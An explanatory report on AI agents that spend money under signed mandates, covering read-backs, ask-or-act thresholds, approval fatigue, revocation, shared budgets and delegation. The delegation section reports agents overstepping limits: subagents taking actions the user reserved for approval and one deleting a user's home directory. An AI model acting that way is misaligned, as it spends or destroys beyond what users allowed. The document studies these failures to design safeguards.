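Default conditions can prevent expensive mistakes. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) tested how 12 model configurations spent money on data from simulated sellers. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, the agent paid again in 52 of 108 encounters. The benchmark graded spending, not how conditions were drafted, but a default limit of one payment per purchase would stop many such losses. Few users would think to ask for that limit. Dakota's software adds it when a customer requests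 a one-off payment.

### The concert request, translated

Suppose the user types the request while looking at the page for the Saturday show, and each seller has one product code that covers all its floor tickets. The agent's draft might look like this:

| Condition | Value | Origin | Would a verifier check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tickets | 2 | Stated | Yes |
| Maximum price | $1,000 | Stated | Yes |
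| What the maximum covers | Tickets and fees together | Defaulted | Yes |
| Event | Saturday show | Inferred from the open page | Yes |
| Location | Floor tickets | Inferred from "near the main stage" | Yes |
| Seats together | Yes | Inferred from "we're" | No |
| Earliest purchase | Friday, 10:00 | Inferred from "as soon as they go on sale" and the announced sale time | Yes |
| Latest purchase | Friday, midnight | Defaulted | Yes |
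| Sellers | Three ticket sellers, no resale sites | Defaulted | Yes |
| Payment | The user's saved card | Defaulted | Yes |

Only two of the ten values are stated. The user should therefore see the others before signing, with the riskiest assumptions first. The trusted surface could show this text:

> **Buy 2 tickets for up to $1,000 in total, including fees.**
>
> Are these assumptions correct?
> - You want the Saturday show, not the Sunday one.
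> - Any floor ticket counts as "near the main stage", even at the back. The floor may be standing only.
>
> The agent will look for two places together, close to the stage, but the payment system will not check this.
>
> The agent can buy between 10:00 on Friday and midnight, using your saved card, from three ticket sellers and no resale sites. It will not ask you again before it pays.

The text states plainly what "floor" would allow, because a user could approve the better-sounding "floor tickets near the main stage" without realizing that it includes row 22.

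Ordinary code should build the enforceable part of this text from the mandate. If the language model wrote a separate summary, the summary could describe the intended conditions even where the mandate gets them wrong, which would hide the mistake. To help label the values, the system could require the agent to quote the words behind every stated value, much as AutoCedar links each condition to its source sentence, and the screen could list everything else as an assumption. Code can confirm that the user typed "$1,000", but not that the agent correctly interpreted what the amount was for.

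The user may also reply with a condition that the mandate can't express. If they answer "nothing behind row 15", they have stated a limit, but a product code that covers the whole floor can't enforce it. The agent would need to tell the user this rather than accept the correction and produce the same mandate again.

### Do people understand what they approve?

Sharma and colleagues say that reading a request back to the user is like a travel agent repeating an itinerary before booking. This works only if the user pays attention, and there is little direct evidence on how well people understand the conditions they give to AI agents.

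In Yan's study, which comes closest, 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day with 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned tasks. One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, a model handled some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, including spending money.

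The group with rules stopped about 40% of unrequested actions, compared with 60% for the group that decided every action and 54% for the group with a model's help. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, including 31 of the 35 about money, so the rules rarely determined whether an action could go ahead. When the assistant then asked about an unrequested action, participants approved it 67% of the time. In the group with rules, 19 of the 31 people asked about the lounge pass approved it, compared with 11 of 34 in the group that decided every action.

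People in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so that feeling was a poor guide to how many extra purchases they had stopped. But approving an extra purchase doesn't prove that someone misunderstood it, because the money was imaginary and some participants may have liked the idea of a lounge pass. Yan also added participants to the group with rules after the initial random assignment, which makes the comparison between groups less certain.

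Participants in the study rated their own understanding, but the study didn't test it. A direct test would be to show people a read-back like the one above and ask which of these purchases it permits: two floor tickets at the back, a pair that costs $1,030 with fees, or two places at opposite ends of the floor. The mandate would stop only the second, so a user who expects it to stop all three has misunderstood what they are signing.

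## When should the agent act, ask or decline?

On Friday the agent finds two floor seats in row 22 for $900. The mandate permits the purchase, but the agent still has to choose between buying the seats, asking the user, and leaving them. (A merchant may also insist on confirmation, whatever the agent would have chosen.)

The idea that software should ask a question only when the answer is worth the interruption is older than language models. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) traces it to design principles by the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, who recommended that programs consider uncertainty about a user's goals and resolve it through dialogue when the benefit justifies it.

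### The basic rule

Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the purchase, *L* the loss if they don't, and *c* the cost of asking, including the annoyance. Assume for now that a question always settles the matter. If the user wants the tickets, the agent buys them either way, and asking has wasted *c*. If the user doesn't want them, asking prevents the loss *L*. The agent should therefore ask when

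(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*

which is the same as asking when *p* is below 1 − *c*/*L*. As an illustration, suppose a question costs the user the equivalent of $1:

| Purchase | Loss if unwanted | Ask if confidence is below |
|---|---|---|
| Item that costs $12 to return | $12 | About 92% |
| Non-refundable tickets | $900 | About 99.9% |

The loss is what the user can't get back, which may be much less than the price. A $900 television that the user can return for a full refund, paying only $12 postage, belongs in the first row.

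To include the option of declining, let *B* be the benefit of a wanted purchase, meaning what it is worth to the user minus what it costs. The average results are:

| Choice | Average result |
|---|---|
| Buy now | *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* |
| Ask, and buy only if the user agrees | *pB* − *c* |
| Decline | 0 |

Suppose the tickets would be worth $1,100 to a user who wanted them, so *B* is $200, and the agent is 80% confident that the user wants them. Buying now loses $20 on average, while asking gains $159. If the agent can't reach the user, it should decline unless it is more than 82% confident, because a wrong purchase loses much more than a right one gains.

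### When the answer comes late or doesn't settle the matter

Popular tickets may sell out, with probability *d*, while the agent waits for a reply. The agent should then ask only when (1 − *p*)*L* exceeds *c* + *dpB*. If *d* is 50% and the other figures are as before, the threshold for acting without asking falls from 99.9% to about 90%. For a fan who values the same tickets at $1,800, it falls to 67%. The agent can avoid this risk by asking on Monday, before the sale.

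The user may also approve without reading the question. If they catch an unwanted purchase only half the time, the threshold for the $12 item drops from 92% to 83%, because asking prevents fewer mistakes but costs the same. A user who misreads the question might refuse tickets they wanted.

Many questions remove only some of the uncertainty. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general method for these cases. The agent lists the possible intents and their probabilities. For each answer the user might give, it updates the probabilities and works out the best choice. The value of the question is the average result after an answer minus the result of the best choice now. The agent asks the question when this value exceeds the penalty for asking. A question about paper or electronic tickets has no value if the agent would buy the same seats either way.

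They tested the method on flight choices, ambiguous shopping requests and guessing games, and it matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative was to ask questions until the model's confidence reached a fixed threshold. In one guessing game, the best threshold was 90% when the penalty for each question was low but 50% when it was ten times higher, so a threshold that suits one purchase may be wrong for another. At the highest penalty tested, an agent that never asked anything did better than the method.

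Sometimes the user can easily correct a mistake afterwards. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes this option in a similar method. When simulated users could correct an answer, the agent asked fewer questions and relied on the corrections. Similarly, a shopping agent could buy refundable tickets and immediately tell the user, but this wouldn't work for non-refundable ones.

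An agent can also look for the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) treats the user's attention as a limited resource shared by several tasks, so finding the answer this way leaves the user free to help with another task. The open web page or the user's calendar might show which night they meant, but neither would show whether row 22 is close enough.

### How uncertainty sets a price ceiling

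If the user had not given a price limit, the agent would have to propose one. Suppose it knows only that the tickets are worth between $800 and $1,200 to the user, with every value equally likely. If the user minds overpaying by $10 exactly as much as they enjoy saving $10, the agent should propose a limit of $1,000, the average value.

Most people would probably mind overpaying more. Suppose this user counts each dollar of overpayment four times as heavily as a dollar of benefit. At a price *x*, the average benefit is (1,200 − *x*)² ÷ 800 and the average overpayment is (*x* − 800)² ÷ 800. The ceiling is the price at which the benefit equals four times the overpayment:

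(1,200 − *x*)² = 4(*x* − 800)²

Taking square roots gives 1,200 − *x* = 2(*x* − 800), so *x* is about $933. The user's average valuation hasn't changed, but the uncertainty has lowered the ceiling by $67. If a question narrowed the range to $950–$1,050, the ceiling would rise to about $983. So the agent has a reason to ask about price even when the answer is unlikely to change its best guess.

### Do models notice what is missing?

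All these calculations need a value for *p*, and an agent that overlooks a gap in the request will set *p* too high. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models office tasks with missing information and a tool for asking the user. Over 100 sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the first two asked, their first question came about halfway through the task on average. In the concert example, the sale could already have opened by then. All three models are older than the current leading ones.

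More reasoning doesn't necessarily help. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was set above low. It seemed to use the extra reasoning to improve its answer rather than to check whether it had understood the request.

Training can make a model ask more often. An agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague requests, and it correctly decided whether to ask in 84% of all cases, including requests that were already complete. Other methods with similar rates of asking differed substantially in accuracy, so how often an agent asks is a poor measure of its judgement.

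Separating two kinds of doubt also helps an agent decide when to ask. An agent may be unsure because many products look alike or because the user forgot to mention a size, and a single confidence score mixes the two. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had agents separately rate their confidence in the next action and how incomplete the request was. If the incompleteness rating reached a threshold, ordinary code made the agent ask. On shopping tasks, half of which lacked important details, this balanced missed and unnecessary questions better than two single-score methods did, for all five models tested.

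The agent also has to estimate *L*. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five programming-agent setups on vague instructions for running computer systems. Cues about how much damage an action could do only weakly affected the agents' behaviour, whereas under the basic rule a larger possible loss should make them much more cautious.

### Do the questions help?

Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Oracle Communication*, tested agents with simulated users whose requests contained gaps or errors. Some users changed their goals along the way. Each user had limited patience, and a rejected proposal used up more of it than a question did.

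| Type of task | Success without asking | With simple questions | With the best method tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 52.5% | 54.8% | 58.0% |
| Retail customer service | 49.9% | 67.6% | 71.6% |
| Airline customer service | 46.6% | 55.3% | 59.5% |

Questions helped much less in shopping than in customer service, where agents change orders and bookings. This may be partly because only about 36% of the simple method's questions in the shopping tasks were about a requirement that was still missing, compared with 59% in retail customer service. One of the more elaborate methods succeeded in 45.6% of shopping tasks, which was worse than never asking.

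Zhang and colleagues also examined 16,596 sessions from a real agent platform. Among the sessions on which two judges agreed, 23.7% showed some mismatch between what the user asked for and what they wanted. The figure isn't specific to purchases, and some of the mismatches may have been minor. Still, it suggests that an agent should rarely start out close to 99.9% confident that it has understood a request.

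### Can the agent trust its own confidence?

Agents tend to overestimate their chances of success. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted 77% success. Asking the model to look for bugs in the work, rather than just assess it, gave the most accurate estimates. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found a similar gap on long tasks. Halfway through, the agents' average confidence was 77%, but they succeeded only 31% of the time. By the end it had fallen to 65%, still about twice their success rate.

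*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tried to correct this by rewarding a model for confidence that matched its later results. The model got better at predicting which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail. In a simulated shopping test, it succeeded too rarely to show whether the training had helped.

These three studies measured whether an agent would complete a task that had a known correct result. The *p* in the ask-or-act rule is instead the chance that the user wants the purchase, and an agent could be good at predicting task completion but bad at predicting what the user wants. In the concert ticket example, an agent that is 99.95% sure but right only 95% of the time skips a $1 question and loses $45 on average.

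Checking such high confidence would also take a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one purchase in 900 is unwanted, a company would need about 2,700 similar purchases without a single unwanted one. An agent's own estimate of what the user wants is therefore unlikely to justify making a large, non-refundable purchase without asking, but clear instructions from the user or a risk that the tickets will sell out can.

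### Three problems with thresholds

Bhatia and Neuman recommend a separate score for how well an action matches the user's intent, but they see three problems in turning that score into a decision.

**Measuring risk.** The confidence an agent needs before acting depends on the risk. Bhatia and Neuman would measure risk mainly by whether anyone can undo the action, because that determines whether a mistake has any remedy. This is a good reason to treat non-refundable tickets differently from a returnable television, but the size of the possible loss matters too. Nobody can return a $3 coffee after drinking it, yet if asking the user costs $1, the basic rule calls for asking only when confidence is below 67%. An estimate of the money and effort the user can't recover accounts for both reversibility and size.

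**Calibrating without ground truth.** Companies can't observe what users wanted, so they often tune the threshold on acceptance rates. But a user may accept row 22 only because returning the tickets is too much trouble. A threshold tuned this way could let the agent make more and more purchases that users merely put up with. Users' direct answers before a purchase are better data, but the agent gets them only when it asks.

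A high threshold for acting without asking can be less safe than it looks, because the system asks constantly and warning fatigue can lead users to approve requests without reading them. Bhatia and Neuman therefore treat the threshold as a decision about people as well as software. A good deal of evidence for their concern comes from programming agents, which have been asking for permission at scale for longer than shopping agents have.

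### What people do with repeated requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so this rate alone shows little about how carefully users check them. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers may have been less careful because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects.

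Weaker evidence from real projects supports the same conclusion. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Approval rates rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth, while the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over the period. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but the study did not directly measure its quality.

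Some users stop reviewing approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent approve its own actions, and in 31 the approval request hadn't made clear what would happen, with some cases involving both. According to CFA UK's summary of Anthropic's usage data, new users turn on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%, although experienced users also interrupt the agent more often.

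A user who ignores most requests gets little protection from them. This table applies the rates from Anthropic's experiment to the earlier purchases, purely as an illustration:

| Chance that the user catches an unwanted purchase | $12 loss: ask below | $900 loss: ask below |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 92% | 99.9% |
| 17% | 51% | 99.3% |
| 5% | Never | 97.8% |

In the bottom row, a question about the $12 item costs $1 and saves at most 60 cents on average. Shoppers may well read a request to spend $900 more carefully than programmers read their fiftieth request to run a command. But every unnecessary question about a small purchase could make the user less attentive to the next question about a large one, and the $1 cost in the basic rule doesn't include that effect.

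Fatigue also makes approvals an unreliable guide to what users want. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests under time pressure. An agent that treated ten such clicks as a preference might stop asking about purchases the user had approved without considering them.

### Asking less often

Standing rules reduce the number of requests but don't necessarily save time. In Yan's study, people who were asked about every action saw 18 requests in the simulated day, while those who set rules first saw 10.9 on average. Including the time spent setting rules, they took 129 seconds rather than 142, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with a model's help saw 10 requests, because the model approved eight routine actions and referred the rest. It referred all seven actions that went beyond the assigned tasks, though participants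 often approved them anyway.

An automated check can also block an action instead of asking the user about it. Anthropic's check stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the company's experiment, and its performance didn't decline over long sessions. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. A similar check could catch an order for 20 VIP packages, but it couldn't settle whether row 22 is close enough.

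Another approach is to ask about the whole task at once. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for individual actions. Some of that difference must come from plans containing more to disagree with, but it also suggests that people engage when a decision seems to matter. An open mandate is more like a plan than a single command, which is a reason to ask the user to review it carefully when granting it, rather than send a series of alerts once the agent is acting on it.

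Requests should also describe consequences in terms the user understands. "These tickets are $900, in row 22, and non-refundable" gives the user far more information than "Approve checkout?" The practitioners' study similarly recommends showing whether the user could undo an action.

Most agents still return to the user at checkout. In a survey of 26,000 people in 16 countries, cited by Mastercard (2026), only 9% were open to an AI buying things independently within limits they had set.

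For the concert, the agent could ask on Monday which night the user wants, how far back is acceptable, and what to do if only worse seats are left. The user might tell it to buy them anyway, send a message and wait, or not buy them. AP2's constraints can't express that choice, so the agent's own software would have to follow it. The user could then stay in the meeting on Friday, and the agent wouldn't have to guess whether to buy seats in row 22.

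## What happens to a mandate when the goal changes or the task is passed on?

Suppose a user signs a mandate on Monday for an agent to buy two concert tickets. On Wednesday a friend drops out, and the user wants only one. The signature is still valid because it proves only that the user approved those terms on Monday. If nobody tells the agent about the change, it will buy two tickets on Friday and the purchase will pass every check.

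A user who signed a mandate for two tickets but now wants one needs to tell the agent and sign a new mandate. AP2's line-item test requires the exact quantity in the mandate, so a cart with one ticket fails. Until the user signs a new mandate, the agent can buy two tickets or none.

The facts behind a request can change too. The promoter might move the Saturday show to Sunday and keep the same product codes, so the mandate would still permit tickets for a night the user can't make. Or if floor tickets dropped from $450 to $200 each, a $1,000 limit would let a seller charge two and a half times the going rate for a pair.

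### Expiry

AP2's advice to use the shortest workable lifetime doesn't help here, because the mandate has to last from Monday until Friday and the friend drops out in between. Signing later, say on Thursday evening, would help more because the terms would have to stay accurate for only about a day. But a user who forgets to sign gets no tickets.

A permission can also be set to lapse unless it is renewed at short intervals. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes such renewals as a way to limit how long a permission survives after the controlling system fails. But if software renews the permission automatically, each renewal shows only that the software is still running, not that the user still wants the tickets.

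### Revocation

The user could cancel the mandate on Wednesday, but AP2 version 0.2 defines no message for doing so. It also doesn't cover managing mandates through an outside trusted surface, such as a digital wallet. If the user presses "cancel" in the agent's app, the sellers and the user's wallet have no standard way to find out. A faulty or hostile agent could keep using the mandate until it expires. The user could ask the bank to block the card, but this would also stop their other payments on that card.

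*Verifiable spending mandates*, Bernstein's documentation for a software project, describes a simple alternative in which a signed log entry revokes a mandate and the software refuses any later action under it. The original mandate stays intact as evidence, and a revocation signed with the wrong key has no effect.

This protects the user only if verifiers check the log. Bhatia and Neuman point out that some permissions are useful because a verifier can check them offline, and that immediate revocation brings back the need for an online check. A seller that updates its list of cancelled mandates once an hour could accept one that the user cancelled 59 minutes earlier. A seller that hasn't heard about the cancellation may still be legally able to hold the user to the purchase, so *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes recording when each revocation reached each company.

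*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a review of research on agents' permissions, adds that what a revocation can prevent depends on how far the operation has progressed. For the concert tickets, the stages would look like this:

| When the cancellation arrives | What can still stop the purchase |
|---|---|
| Before the agent signs a cart | The agent stops, or the verifiers refuse the mandate |
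| Before the wallet releases a payment token | The wallet refuses to release it |
| After the wallet releases the token | The wallet, card network or payment processor cancels the token |
| After the payment | Nothing, so the user needs a refund |

A message confirming the cancellation can also be misleading. If the agent has already placed an order in a seller's queue, the seller's computer can still complete it after the agent's program shuts down and its access token stops working.

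Zhu and Wang propose a stricter procedure. A central record first retires the permission, so that nobody can issue new authority under it. Every company that might still act on the permission then puts up a "fence", which blocks further actions, and reports what it accepted beforehand. The system confirms the revocation only when the reports are complete and consistent. If a company doesn't answer, the result is "indeterminate", however long the system has waited.

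Tests of this method used scripted actions that arrived late. The late action was still accepted in three runs that only sent a cancellation or only retired the central permission, but it was rejected in two runs that also used fences. The tests involved no real providers, and the method needs cooperation from every company that could complete the purchase.

### Amending a mandate or replacing it

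If the user still wants to buy but on different terms, the system can amend the existing mandate or cancel it and create a new one. This choice matters most for mandates that keep a running total.

Dakota's *Amend a mandate* gives the example of an agent that has spent $9,000 of a $10,000 monthly limit. If the user amends the limit to $20,000, the agent has $11,000 left. If the user cancels the mandate and signs a new one for $20,000, the count starts again at zero and the agent can spend another $20,000. The same arithmetic has a stranger result when the user wants to reduce the limit:

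| New monthly limit | Left after an amendment | Left after a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $11,000 | $20,000 |
| $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 |

Replacing the mandate to cut the limit to $5,000 therefore raises what the agent can still spend that month from $1,000 to $5,000. Amending the mandate instead stops all payments until the next month. Dakota advises telling users this, because "reduce my limit" and "stop paying" sound like different requests.

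Dakota's amendments, which are in early access, can change only the amounts and the list of payees. A payee can be added only if the mandate limits the total amount or number of payments. Without such a limit, each payee has its own budget, so adding one would raise total spending beyond what the user approved. The signature on an amendment covers the new version number, so no one can reuse the signature for a later version. Earlier versions stay readable.

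AP2 has no procedure for amending a mandate. The concert-goer could sign a new pair of open mandates for one ticket, but the old pair for two tickets would remain valid until it expired. An agent that held both pairs could buy three tickets. The user therefore needs a way to withdraw the old mandates before signing new ones.

### Asking again

All these tools depend on somebody noticing the change. The simplest way to find out is for the agent to ask on Thursday, "Do you still want two tickets for Saturday?" If answering bothers the user as much as losing $1, and could prevent the purchase of an unwanted $450 ticket, the question is worth asking whenever the chance of a change exceeds 1 in 450. Plans involving two people probably change more often than that over four days.

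*Security Considerations and Requirements for Intent-Based Requests in Agentic Systems* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, lists several possible responses when an agent's actions drift from a request. The system could ask for confirmation again, refuse the action, do less, renegotiate the terms or fall back on another procedure. The draft separates a broken condition from a missing check because the two need different evidence. A log of the agent's purchases would show an order for three tickets, but it wouldn't show that the agent failed to ask on Thursday as it was supposed to.

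Some changes can be detected without asking the user. Under the proposal described earlier for conditions on outside facts, the promoter could sign a statement that the show is still scheduled for Saturday, and the seller could check it just before the sale. This would catch a rescheduled concert, but not a change in the friend's plans unless the friend also had to sign a statement.

### Who counts the money?

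A budget works only if someone adds up the earlier payments. Suppose the user allows $1,000 for the whole concert trip, including trains and a hotel, and the agent has spent $900. It then submits a $100 payment to each of two wallets for approval at the same moment. Both wallets have a record of the $900 but not of each other's new payment, so each calculates a total of $1,000 and approves. The agent has spent $1,100. If the wallets had never shared a count, each could have approved payments up to the full $1,000.

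A single company can make the same mistake if its software reads the total and updates it in separate steps, because two requests can both read $900 before either adds its $100. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* recommends checking the total and reserving the money in one indivisible step. The first request then reserves the last $100, leaving nothing for the second.

If a seller doesn't reply, the system can't tell whether the order went through. Releasing the $100 risks a duplicate purchase, while keeping it reserved could needlessly stop the agent from spending it. A common remedy is to give every attempt at the same purchase the same identifier, so that the seller can recognize a retry and return the original result instead of selling a second item.

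AP2 requires the agent to wait for a rejection before it signs an overlapping purchase, but it doesn't require verifiers to refuse one. A verifier that tests a budget must add each approved payment to the running total, but the specification doesn't explain how several verifiers should share that total. Its wording on overlapping purchases is also confusing. One passage assigns the agent's duty to its "non-deterministic portion", meaning the language model, although AP2 elsewhere suggests that deterministic code do the check. The requirement to wait for a rejection would also block the second payment under a monthly mandate if the first succeeded.

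*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of version 0.2, adopts a more workable reading, in which each closed mandate authorizes one purchase and an agent may reuse an open mandate only if the mandate's recurrence and budget constraints allow it and the cumulative limits still hold. The paper rates the reuse of a valid mandate as a medium risk, at 6.3 out of 10 for a single agent and 6.7 where several agents can use the mandate at once.

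The problem predates AP2 version 0.2. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) criticized the first version for not requiring verifiers to ensure that an agent used a mandate only once.

The most reliable solution is to keep one running total of spending. Bernstein checks every payment against a single ledger and refuses any that would exceed the cap. A user can get a similar effect by allowing only one card, if the card's issuer receives and applies the limit. Another option is to divide the budget in advance, with $500 for each wallet. The wallets then can't overspend together, but neither can approve a $600 hotel bill, even if the agent hasn't spent anything.

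### What recurring payments already do

Banks have long handled permissions for future payments. In the UK, a customer can set up a variable recurring payment, which lets an outside company make payments from the customer's account within agreed limits, such as a maximum per payment and per month. The customer's bank applies the limits and can easily count the payments because they all leave an account it runs.

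India has detailed rules for e-mandates, which permit recurring payments by card, prepaid account or the country's instant payment system, UPI. The Reserve Bank of India's *Digital Payments* (2026) consolidated them in April 2026. The main protections are:

- **Consent.** Customers need an extra authentication step to register, change or withdraw a mandate, according to SCC Online's *Digital Payments E-mandate Framework*.
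- **Expiry.** Customers must learn how long the mandate lasts when they register it, as KPMG (2026) notes.
- **Notice.** The card or account issuer must notify the customer at least 24 hours before each payment and again afterwards.
- **Amount.** After the first payment, later ones of up to 15,000 rupees can go through without extra authentication. Indian Cooperative's *RBI notifies E-Mandate framework 2026* reports a higher limit of 100,000 rupees for insurance premiums, mutual fund subscriptions and credit card bills.

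The 24-hour notice would be useful for the concert. An agent that finds seats on Friday morning can't wait a day to buy them, but the sale time is known in advance, so the agent could send the message "I will buy two tickets tomorrow for up to $1,000" on Thursday morning. The user would then have a day to mention the friend. Extra authentication for withdrawals is less clearly worth copying. It prevents a stranger from cancelling someone's insurance payments, but it would also slow down a user who urgently needs to stop an agent.

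### Passing the task to another agent

The user's agent might also give the job to a specialist, such as a ticket-buying agent run by another company. As a basic rule, authority can stay the same or narrow at each step but never widen. An agent allowed to spend $1,000 at three sellers could let a second agent spend $900 at one of them, but not $1,200.

Narrowing each permission separately doesn't limit what the helpers can do together. If the agent sends one helper to each of the three sellers and lets each spend $1,000 on two tickets, no helper has more authority than the original agent had, but together they could buy six tickets for $3,000. The helpers need a shared count, just as the wallets did.

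The current version of AP2 doesn't cover delegating mandates between agents. An open mandate contains one agent's public key, so a second agent can't use its own key to sign purchases under that mandate. The first agent can still describe the task to the second in ordinary words, let it choose the seats, and sign for whatever the second agent chose.

Hand-offs also complicate revocation. Suppose the ticket agent works for both the user and a neighbour. If the user cancels, it should lose the user's permission but keep the neighbour's. *VERA* (2026) therefore requires a revocation to name the particular hand-off it withdraws, instead of disabling the agent or everything below it. Zhu and Wang add that any shared work the agent continues must be explicitly moved to the remaining permission. Otherwise, the agent could keep using the user's authority while appearing to use the neighbour's.

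### How often restrictions get lost

A system can lose a user's restrictions without being attacked. *MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident from July 2026 in which a user asked OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, to clean up one project folder, and a subagent instead deleted most of the user's home directory.

The MasDrift benchmark contains 600 office tasks in areas such as finance and healthcare. Each task combines work the agents should do with actions the user has reserved for later approval. In one finance task, the agents must check supplier payments and prepare a batch, but must not send any money. They have the tools for both kinds of action, so they could finish the job without waiting for approval.

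Xu and colleagues compared a single agent, networks of two to eight equal agents, and hierarchies in which supervisors divide the work among subordinates. These are the averages for five models, without any added protection:

| Structure | Tasks completed | Tasks with a reserved action |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 85.1% | 0.4% |
| Equal agents | 86.1% | 0.7% |
| One level of supervisors | 93.9% | 2.7% |
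| Two levels | 98.1% | 11.7% |
| Three levels | 98.6% | 19.8% |

Adding a third level of supervisors raised the share of tasks completed by half a percentage point and the share of tasks in which agents took a reserved action by eight points. The number of agents doesn't explain the increase in overstepping, because a network of eight equal agents had as many workers as the deepest hierarchy and rarely overstepped. Deeper hierarchies also involved more hand-offs and tool use, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of depth.

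When a restriction was lost or weakened, the change occurred at the first hand-off in more than 70% of cases. The choice of worker model affected whether this caused harm. With GPT-5.6 Sol in every role, restrictions were lost or weakened in 44.7% of runs, but hierarchies took reserved actions in only 1.0% of tasks. With Sol as the lead and the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano doing the work, hierarchies took reserved actions in 24.9% of tasks. Testing only the all-Sol team would have made the mixed team seem safer than it was.

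### Check the original or pass the limits along?

Xu and colleagues tested two defences. One compared every action with a policy derived from the user's original request and stored outside the team. The other passed a policy from agent to agent, and each agent could narrow but not widen it.

| Defence | Reserved actions | Required actions blocked | Largest effect on completion |
|---|---|---|---|
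| Check against the original request | Fewer with every set of models | Up to 3.5% | 4.5 points |
| Pass a narrowing policy along | None | Up to 54.5% | 36.3 points |

The second defence prevented every reserved action, but largely because agents narrowed the policy too much. A supervisor often can't predict what a subordinate will need. The rule that authority should only narrow is sound as an upper limit, but a system that follows it can easily become useless. The figures for the first defence may overstate the remaining danger, because the main tests automatically approved every request for confirmation, and a real user might have refused some.

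The seller checks the cart against the user's signed mandate, however many agents handle the request for concert tickets, so a careless hand-off can't raise a $1,000 limit to $1,200. But a preference that the mandate can't express, such as "nothing behind row 15", passes between agents only as text, and it is most likely to be lost at the first hand-off. Jiang and colleagues note that some systems can show each agent only the previous agent's reply, which may leave out earlier instructions. They recommend attaching the restrictions to the request at the start, carrying them through every step, and checking them again when the request passes between companies and when an agent is about to act.

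MasDrift's tasks have fixed restrictions, so they don't test what happens when the user changes their mind. If the user asked for two tickets on Monday and their friend then dropped out, a check against Monday's request would still approve two. The stored request has to include later changes, and the system has to check every agent's purchase against it.

### Confidence scores between companies

An agent could also pass on how sure it is that a purchase matches what the user wants. Bhatia and Neuman argue that such a score loses its meaning when it reaches another company without the evidence behind it. The receiving agent then has three options:

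1. It can trust the number and inherit a judgement that it can't check.
2. It can make its own estimate, although it may not have the user's original words.
3. It can ask for the evidence, which may mean receiving the user's private conversations.

Suppose the user's agent expects the concert to have seats like those in the earlier example, where row 6 was certain to suit the user and row 22 had a 50% chance. If it considers the two rows equally likely to be available, it might report 75% confidence that floor tickets will suit the user. If the ticket company's agent then finds only row 22 and applies the 75% to those seats, it overestimates the chance that the user will like them. The 75% could also date from before the friend dropped out.

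Bhatia and Neuman conclude that a score sent without evidence is worse than no score if the recipient simply trusts it, because without a score, the recipient at least knows that information is missing. They want companies to send a summary of the evidence or drop the score, though they don't know whether a summary can be informative enough without revealing too much.

Credit scores are a possible counterexample, since lenders use them without seeing every transaction behind them. But lenders can check the scores against later repayments, and companies have no equally clear record of what shoppers wanted. A score might still be useful between two companies that define it the same way and regularly test it against users' answers. Otherwise, the ticket company's agent should ignore the 75% and have the user's agent ask the user whether row 22 is acceptable.

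## What happens when the purchase and the mandate do not match?

Suppose that on Friday the agent finds two adjacent seats in row 6 for $980, and the seller adds $40 in fees. The total is $1,020, $20 over the limit the user signed on Monday. The user might be willing to pay the extra $20, but the mandate forbids the purchase.

### Which check catches the extra $20?

The agent's own software should detect the mismatch first, when it compares 102000 cents with the maximum of 100000 before signing the closed mandate. If the software does not sign, the agent can move straight to another offer.

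If the agent's software skips this check, the user's wallet detects that the price is over the limit and does not release a payment token. The seller wouldn't object, because only the payment mandate contains the price limit.

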